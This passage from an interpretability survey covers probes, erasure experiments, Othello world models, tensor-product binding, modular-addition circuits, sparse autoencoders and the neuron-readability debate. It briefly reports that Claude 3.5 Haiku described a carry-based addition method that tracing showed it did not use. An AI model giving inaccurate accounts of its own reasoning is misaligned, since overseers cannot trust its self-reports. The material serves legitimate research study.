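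A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some general truth directions and others that apply only to certain subjects, and that training a probe on one subject tends to find a mixture of the two. This explains why earlier studies disagreed, but the sycophancy result could have another explanation. A model that defers to an expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case it wasn't lying and a truth probe had no lie to detect. The combined probe might then have learned to detect that the model had switched.

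More varied training examples solve some of these problems. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a single direction to statements about cities and translations and to their negations. In 15 models fine-tuned from the same original, this direction separated new true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. But when the threshold was set to allow a false-positive rate of only 1%, the direction typically found half of the cases it should have.

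Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection remains. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models playing people from the past, who would have believed things now known to be false. The probes worked well on ordinary statements in this new setting, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 in two models, but the researchers warn that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Testing on more topics cannot fully settle this, because likely statements are more often true on almost any topic. The tests also need statements whose likelihood and truth don't match, such as popular misconceptions and surprising facts.

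### What it takes to show use

A probe that passes all these controls shows that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, and that training made it easier to decode than in a random network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that philosophers would not count this as representation unless the activations also have the function of carrying that information to guide behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for generating hypotheses and for uses that require only detection.

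To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to change the part of the activations that encodes it, leave the rest alone, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In the lender's network, moving an approved applicant's activations from (2, 0) to (1, 1) changes the answer of the probe for past defaults, but the sum is still 2 and the network still approves the loan. Moving them from (2, 0) to (1, 0) instead doesn't change that probe's answer, but the network now refuses the loan. Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a language model. Pushing its activations along the subject-specific truth directions made it more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction, which predicted truth across every subject, made it slightly worse.

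## Experiments that alter a network's representations

A probe can show what information a network's activations contain, but researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses that information. They may erase information about a property, copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, or shift the activations along a direction a probe has found.

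### Erasing a property

In the lender's network with hidden units A and B, the four applicants without a past default have an average vector of (1.5, 0), and the four with one have an average of (0.75, 1). To erase past defaults from the vectors, a researcher removes the part of each vector that lies along the difference between these averages, (−0.75, 1), and keeps the part along the perpendicular direction, (4, 3). For example, (2, 0) becomes (1.28, 0.96) and (0, 2) becomes (0.96, 0.72).

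The two groups now have the same average, and the best linear probe identifies past defaults correctly in only five cases out of eight, down from seven. Yet all eight decisions stay the same, because A + B is at least 1.68 for every approved applicant and at most 1.12 for every refused one, with the cut-off at 1.5. The network needs past defaults to compute A and B, but its final step does not depend on distinguishing defaulters from other applicants. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead makes A + B zero for every applicant, so the network refuses them all.

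Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to study how BERT predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property in BERT's final vectors and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers, each trained on what was left, until one could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Removing hundreds of directions from vectors of 768 entries might damage any model, so for comparison they removed the same number of random directions. In this experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it got 94% of them right before any removal.

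| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
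| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer, as the lender's network does with past defaults. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed performance, although six cases are too few to estimate a correlation well.

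The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests, because random removal did nearly as much damage. Both kinds of removal reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words to 4.7%. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy returned to about its original level or above for the other properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the erasure must have destroyed other information too.

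Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They had to remove more directions than the original tests did, and for two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property. They then tried two more precise methods, one of which removes differences between averages, as in the loan example. These methods removed 41 directions for grammatical relations instead of 779, and removing 41 random directions did almost no harm. Erasing grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 79% with one method and 87% with the other. BERT's final step therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but losing them lowers its accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 87.

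The precise methods also give different results for where a property matters. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing part-of-speech information had its main effect in layer 11, while probes read this information best in earlier layers. All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, so a property could survive in a nonlinear form and still affect the output. They can also remove other properties that usually occur with the target.

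### Copying activations between inputs

In patching, as McCoy and colleagues describe it, a researcher takes whole parts of the network's representation of one input and puts them into its representation of another. The researcher does not need to find a direction for the property first. Suppose the network approves an applicant who has only an income, with the vector (2, 0), and refuses one who has only a guarantor, with the vector (1, 0). Copying A from the first applicant into the second changes the refusal to an approval, while copying B changes nothing, so the difference between the two decisions depends on A.

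The result depends on which inputs the researcher pairs. An applicant with a past default and a guarantor has the vector (0, 2), and the applicant with only an income has (2, 0). The network approves both. Copying A from (0, 2) into (2, 0) gives (0, 0), which the network refuses even though it approved both applicants. Copying B instead gives (2, 2), a state that no applicant produces, so the network's response may show little about how it normally works. Patching also locates a difference without showing what it represents. The applicants in the first pair differ in both income and guarantor, so the test cannot show which of these facts A carries. To find out, the researcher needs pairs that differ in only one respect.

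### A board inside a network

The best-known case of editing along a probe's direction uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square grid. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The transformer received each game as a list of the squares played, with no description of the board, the discs or the rules.

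On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result. A non-linear probe could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then tested whether the network used this board:

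1. Run the network on part of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, for example changing a white disc to black.
3. Adjust the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe reports the new board.
4. Do the same in the following layers, because they otherwise bring back information about the old board.
5. Compare the network's top predictions with the moves that are legal on the new board.

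The edits reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. They also worked on boards that legal play can never produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards could not have occurred in training, so the network was not simply recalling which moves had followed them.

Li and colleagues used a non-linear probe because linear ones did badly with the labels "black" and "white". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, switched to "mine" and "yours" and found the linear representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports success with labels defined relative to the player whose turn it is, even in a network with a single layer.

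Simple arithmetic explains the difference. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then the product of the two numbers is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe cannot multiply two quantities in the activations, but a non-linear probe can learn to. The first probe had probably been converting the network's "mine" and "yours" into the researchers' labels, black and white.

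The new labels made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer, instead of making many small adjustments. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Both methods worked despite using different labels, so a successful edit shows that the network uses the information, but not that the researcher's labels match how the network represents it.

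The network's board representation does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a second, simpler procedure for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler procedure.

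The board representation also has more than one linear description. The probes give 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that learns one vector per square and one per state, and combines them by multiplication. It was 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the separate directions. An ordinary compression of those directions to the same size was only 85% accurate. The learned vectors also reflected the layout of the board, since about 60% of the squares with the vectors nearest to a given square's were its neighbours on the board.

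Edits based on this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself composes squares and states in this way. It could have learned all 192 combinations of the 64 squares and three states separately.

### A formula for a network's representations

A language model could hardly store a separate direction for every word in every position. McCoy and colleagues proposed that trained networks bind words to positions in the way Smolensky had designed by hand, with tensor products. They tested this with a method called DISCOVER, which tries to replace a network's representations with a formula:

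vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector for an element of the input, such as a word, and each r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ is the outer product that binds them. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the total to fit the network's coordinates. The researchers decide which roles to use, and a training procedure finds the vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output closest to the network's activations. They then feed that output to the rest of the network in place of the activations and count how often the network still produces the right answer.

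Their first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of up to six letters. They compared five sets of roles, shown here for the list Q, M, Z, C.

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 6 |
| Position from the right | third to last | 6 |
| Both positions | second from the left, third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | 729 |
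| No order | present | 1 |

For recurrent networks that reversed lists, the formula that used positions from both the left and the right gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks. Using only positions from the right worked nearly as well, while using only positions from the left worked badly. This makes sense because a reversed list begins with the last letter. Across three tasks and four kinds of network, the formula with both positions averaged at least 97%.

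Roles based on neighbouring letters, which resemble the input code of the 1986 past-tense network, always did worse, even though there were far more of them. The scheme without order failed on all three tasks, but it worked fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. They gave it six tasks: solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. GPT-OSS answered 76% of the logic problems correctly and at least 94% in every other task.

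In the most successful scheme, roles were specific to each task and each token's vector also encoded all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" combines "The", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" in this vector records both that it is the subject and that the vector belongs to the verb. The researchers replaced the vectors for the changing part of the prompt in all 25 layers, left the fixed instructions alone, and let GPT-OSS write its answer. Its accuracy stayed close to normal, with the largest gap, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse, which suggests that each vector in GPT-OSS also contains information about earlier tokens.

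These figures count correct answers and do not measure fidelity. GPT-OSS got about a quarter of the logic problems wrong, and the formula could match its accuracy without making the same mistakes.

In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences without a mistake from the vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's imitations of them, although it had trained only on the real vectors. The researchers take this as evidence that the model's code has a symbolic structure with some noise, and that the formula leaves out the noise. As with the rules and automata that were more accurate than the networks they came from, a cleaner description can hide a network's faults, and someone who studied only the formula would not learn which sentences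 the full stop's vector records poorly.

### Moving a word by arithmetic

If a representation is a sum of bound words, it should be possible to change one part by subtraction and addition. Suppose GPT-OSS reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To move the adjective, the researchers compute

new vector = old vector − ("polite" as object adjective) + ("polite" as subject adjective)

GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, and the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, worked 97.8% of the time. Moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95% of the time.

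Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the parts of a tensor product cannot cause anything because they are not present separately. In these experiments, subtracting one part and adding another changed the model's answer as predicted, although neither part was stored on its own. Even if only the whole vector has a causal role, we can use the parts to predict how changes to the vector will affect the answer.

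The edits did more than move words along a line. In both of these sentences, "popular" is the fifth word:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

One edit moves "popular" to "librarian" in the first sentence, and a different edit does so in the second. Both make "popular" the eighth word, but "librarian" is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the second. If only word order mattered, either edit should work on either sentence. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the right kind of sentence. McCoy and colleagues also ran 16 tests in which they applied an edit to the wrong kind. These edits worked at most 7% of the time in 12 of the tests, but between 38% and 61% of the time in the other four, all of which involved clauses beginning with "who". GPT-OSS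 therefore seems to encode grammatical position, perhaps mixed with word order in some sentences.

### Leaving combinations out

The formula could fit well even if the network stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items, because W could act as a lookup table with one entry per combination. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some combinations while fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network binds letters to positions consistently, the fitted formula should also predict the missing combination. If not, the best available strategy is to assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which succeeds once in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 attempts when three combinations are withheld.

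To check the test, they built one network with consistent binding and another with an unrelated random vector for each combination. The formula fitted both networks well when every combination was included in the fitting. When some were left out, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second. A good fit to every combination is therefore poor evidence of consistent binding, and leaving some combinations out is the better test.

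Nearly all the trained networks passed. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks and failed on arithmetic, even though edits to numbers had worked well there. So a successful edit doesn't guarantee that a representation has reusable parts. The results also depended on adding a penalty during fitting that discouraged lookup tables. In preliminary tests on sentences with five missing combinations, the formula was about 0% correct without the penalty and between 86% and 90% correct with it. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using combinations that they then left out of the final test.

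The missing combinations were new to the formula, but the networks had been trained on all kinds of combinations. The test therefore doesn't show that a network can handle a word in a position where that word never appeared in training. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce consistent codes only for the combinations it includes. Networks would then have much of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, but without the guarantee that it extends to every sentence.

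### Rival accounts of binding

Researchers have proposed several other vector codes for binding words to positions. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major ones are special cases of their formula, so a good fit cannot show which of them a network uses. Their results are evidence against simpler accounts, in which a network records only which words are present or learns a separate code for each combination. Other studies have examined the mechanisms language models use to bind objects in a text to their properties, or variables in a program to their values. The formula describes the vectors that GPT-OSS produces but not the mechanism that produces them. Networks usually have no operation that computes an outer product, so they must produce these vectors some other way.

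The choice of roles also limits the conclusions, because the researchers supplied the roles and a richer set can fit a network that uses a simpler one. For example, roles that combine positions from the left and right would also perfectly fit a network that recorded only positions from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether some tensor product fits, not which one. Other methods face the same problem, since there are proofs that any explanation can be made to fit if the matching is loose enough. The sentences and problems also came from fixed templates, and applying DISCOVER to ordinary text would probably require a way to find roles automatically. A companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), argues that tensor products can explain why several existing interpretability methods succeed.

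The researchers, who include Smolensky, conclude that the results favour his position from the older debate, that networks only approximate symbol systems. One of their reasons is that the edits usually worked but failed about one time in ten. A defender of exact symbols could blame those failures on the formula, because the researchers guessed the roles and used the same ones in every layer, although they think the layers probably differ. They consider the full-stop experiment more direct support, because there the formula's vectors worked better than the network's own.

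The results count most clearly against the eliminative view, because a description in terms of words and roles predicted what would happen when researchers changed the network's internal states. That conclusion applies to the tasks they tested, each of which a short symbolic program could solve perfectly. Nobody has written such a program that handles ordinary language as well as a neural network does.

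## Networks whose learned procedures have been worked out

Altering a representation can show that a network uses it, but not how the network produced it or what happens to it next. Reverse engineering a network means working out the steps of its computation. Sawant and Krejčí describe this as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals against the network's behaviour, for example by patching. If a test fails, they revise the parts or the proposals and test again.

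Working out a learned procedure usually means identifying a circuit. One well-known circuit completes repeated phrases. After a text mentions "Aunt Sally", many transformers predict "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. An attention component in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it. A component in a later layer, called an induction head, finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This circuit explains only one of the model's abilities.

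### Adding numbers on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the procedure of a whole network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is modular addition, which people do with 12 instead of 113 when they work out that eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network had roughly 225,000 weights and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the other pairs right.

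On a 12-hour clock, the network's procedure would work like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. An hour is 30°, so 7 becomes *x* = 210° and 8 becomes *y* = 240°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of the tip of the clock's hand.
2. Combine the coordinates to get those of the total angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

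3. Score each possible answer, with angle *z*, by how close it is to the total:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

For 7 + 8, the cosines are −0.87 and −0.5 and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. Step 2 gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the cosine and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the sine. These are the coordinates of 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

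The correct answer, 3, scores only slightly higher than 2 and 4, and on a 113-hour clock the numbers on either side of the correct answer would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with hands that turn at different speeds. If a second hand on the 12-hour clock moves 150° per hour, 3 scores 1 again, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. When the two sets of scores are added, 3 has a total of 2, and the next highest answers, 1 and 5, each have a total of 1. The trained network used five speeds, at which the hand goes round 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times in 113 hours.

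Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The weights that turn the activations of the 512 hidden units into scores for the 113 answers form a table of 57,856 numbers. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each speed, reproduced this table almost exactly. The cosine and sine of the total angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations along those directions. When the researchers removed the five speeds from the network, its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they removed all the others instead, its performance improved slightly.

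Replacing the network's scores with the formula's also reduced the error on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its previous value. A formula that makes smaller errors than the network can hide the network's faults, but here anyone can find those faults by running the network on all 12,769 pairs.

The account also helped explain this network's grokking, its sudden improvement on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five speeds during training and found that the procedure developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised part.

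*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same procedure in a recurrent network, again confirmed by altering the weights. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the procedure because mathematicians had already worked out the trigonometry. Other arithmetic may be harder to explain because, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), some operations have no known formula for researchers to look for.

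### A different procedure for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks do modular addition another way. These networks average the positions of the two numbers on the clock face. For example, 7 and 8 add up to 3 on a clock, and their average lies in the direction halfway between them. The average of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its average on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the lines divide the face like cuts in a pizza, so the network can find the answer by detecting which line the average is on.

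Unlike the first method, this one works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 12 and 6, because they average to the centre, which lies on every line. The right answer's score shrinks as the two numbers get further apart, and the network has to compensate by using other speeds. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart in networks that gave the same answers. Which method a network learned depended on details such as how much it could use attention. Some networks used both methods at once, and others did something more complicated.

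*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions share a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Even if they do, predicting which pairs will be difficult for a particular network requires knowing which version it learned. One network's procedure gives researchers a good guess about the next network's, but they still have to check it.

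### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, and their methods seem less neat. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that a small share of units accounted for most of the arithmetic performance in several models. Each of these units responds to a simple numerical pattern and supports the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one unit might support every answer between 150 and 180, and another every answer ending in 8. Neither is enough to single out 158, but with more units of this kind the right answer usually gets the most support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it explained most of the models' accuracy.

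In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They replaced its blocks of ordinary units with a second trained network whose features are easier to label, and followed the connections from feature to feature. One path estimated the total at around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

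When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The tracing found no such steps. The model probably learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, by being trained to predict the right numbers. Someone who relied on the model's description would expect it to make mistakes by forgetting to carry, rather than by estimating badly.

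### Whether these procedures are rules

The clock procedure passes a strict test of whether a description matches a network because it is far shorter than a list of 12,769 answers, its steps correspond to states inside the network, and altering those states has the predicted effects. But the trigonometric formulas are the researchers' description of what the weights do. The network does not store an instruction to add angles, so "procedure" is a better word than "rule". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take an intermediate position, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

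The procedure also doesn't fit neatly into the older debate about symbols. It describes the network almost exactly, as symbolic theorists would hope, but it operates on continuous angles rather than symbols. For example, it represents 7 as an angle of 210°, which people don't do when they add on paper.

The heuristics in language models look more like rules. "If the difference is between 150 and 180, support those answers" has a condition and a conclusion, and it adds some evidence without determining the answer, much as MYCIN's rules did with their certainty factors. But there is no short description of how the heuristics work as a whole. Someone who understood every one of them would still have to add up their effects to find out whether the model will get a particular arithmetic problem right.

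### Superposition

All this work depends on splitting a network into parts that can be understood individually. Single units are often hard to interpret, and the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

A layer with two units can hold three features if their directions point 120° apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
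|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| bridges | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| invoices | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the input contains only cats, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. If the next layer sets negative results to zero, it recovers the input exactly. But if the input contains both cats and bridges, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the projections for cats and bridges are only 0.5 each. If all three features are present, their vectors sum to zero.

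The arrangement works because most features are rare. If each of the three appears in one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about three inputs in ten thousand. A network that makes occasional errors on these inputs can represent more features. However, unit 1 responds to all three features, which makes the network harder for a person to interpret.

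### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that receives an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, with a fixed length of 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

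‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, so most entries of f are zero for any given input. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers then label each feature by looking at which texts or images activate it. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge came from an autoencoder of this kind.

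The objective rewards short lists, which may not be the ones the network uses. In the three-feature example, an autoencoder can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from cats and bridges at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. If cats and bridges often appeared together, the autoencoder could add a feature for "cats with bridges" in exactly that direction and save λ each time, because the vector has length 1. A researcher who found this feature could not tell from the list whether the network represents the combination as a separate concept. Barez and colleagues list features that split or absorb one another among the method's known problems, along with dictionaries that change when training starts from different random weights.

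Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic test of how well short descriptions predict when features are active gave similar scores for random and trained models. As with probes on untrained networks, the readable patterns can come from the data. The test doesn't measure whether a feature responds to something as simple as a single word or something more abstract, so the features of trained models may still be meaningful. But clearly labelled features are poor evidence that researchers have found what the network learned.

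Autoencoders also leave out parts of the activations that clearly matter to the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that passing a language model's activations through a good autoencoder usually makes the model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit can require autoencoders in several layers, which may worsen its predictions further. According to Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces*, even autoencoders that reconstruct activations accurately consistently fail to eliminate features with several meanings.

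In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features were useful in practice. They tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. A simple linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The commentary *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and controlling models, where autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

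These comparisons favour probes because they leave out a possible advantage of autoencoders. An autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody had thought of, whereas someone has to decide what a probe should look for and collect labelled examples. Defenders of autoencoders can still claim this advantage, but they need to show that the concepts are the model's own. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a further doubt about whether networks have a definite list of features to find.

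### Networks trained with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to analyze, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced almost all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit could then connect to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, then examined the circuit that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

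One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had two important hidden units, one that detected quotation marks and one that distinguished single from double. An attention component then copied the type of mark to the end of the text. These parts could still do the task when the researchers disabled the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task without them.

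A second circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Because a long list would dilute this average, the researchers predicted that the network would make mistakes on long lists, and their tests showed that it did. Few explanations of neural networks have let researchers predict a fault before seeing it in the output.

Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. No company would use that much extra computing power to build its main product, so for now the method is mainly useful for studying how a small model can perform a task.

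### The argument that most neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort to untangle networks was unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons (the hidden units) directly.

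The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Researchers had also found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

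He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated features because they run out of room, the smallest versions should contain the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, although language models may have many more concepts to fit in.

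For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

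The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched it develop might have counted two unrelated jobs. But if a chain of associations is enough to make two things related, almost any mixture could count as one job. Cammarata himself warns against relying on the exact figure.

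A better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since knowing the general topic might be enough. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.

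Tigges and colleagues also found that they could drop the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations with only a 2.9% rise in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, inspecting 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token. These counts do not contradict the claim that each neuron has a clear job, which the team has yet to test.

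*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives Cammarata some support. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. It added "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so its effect was consistent even though the questions were unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

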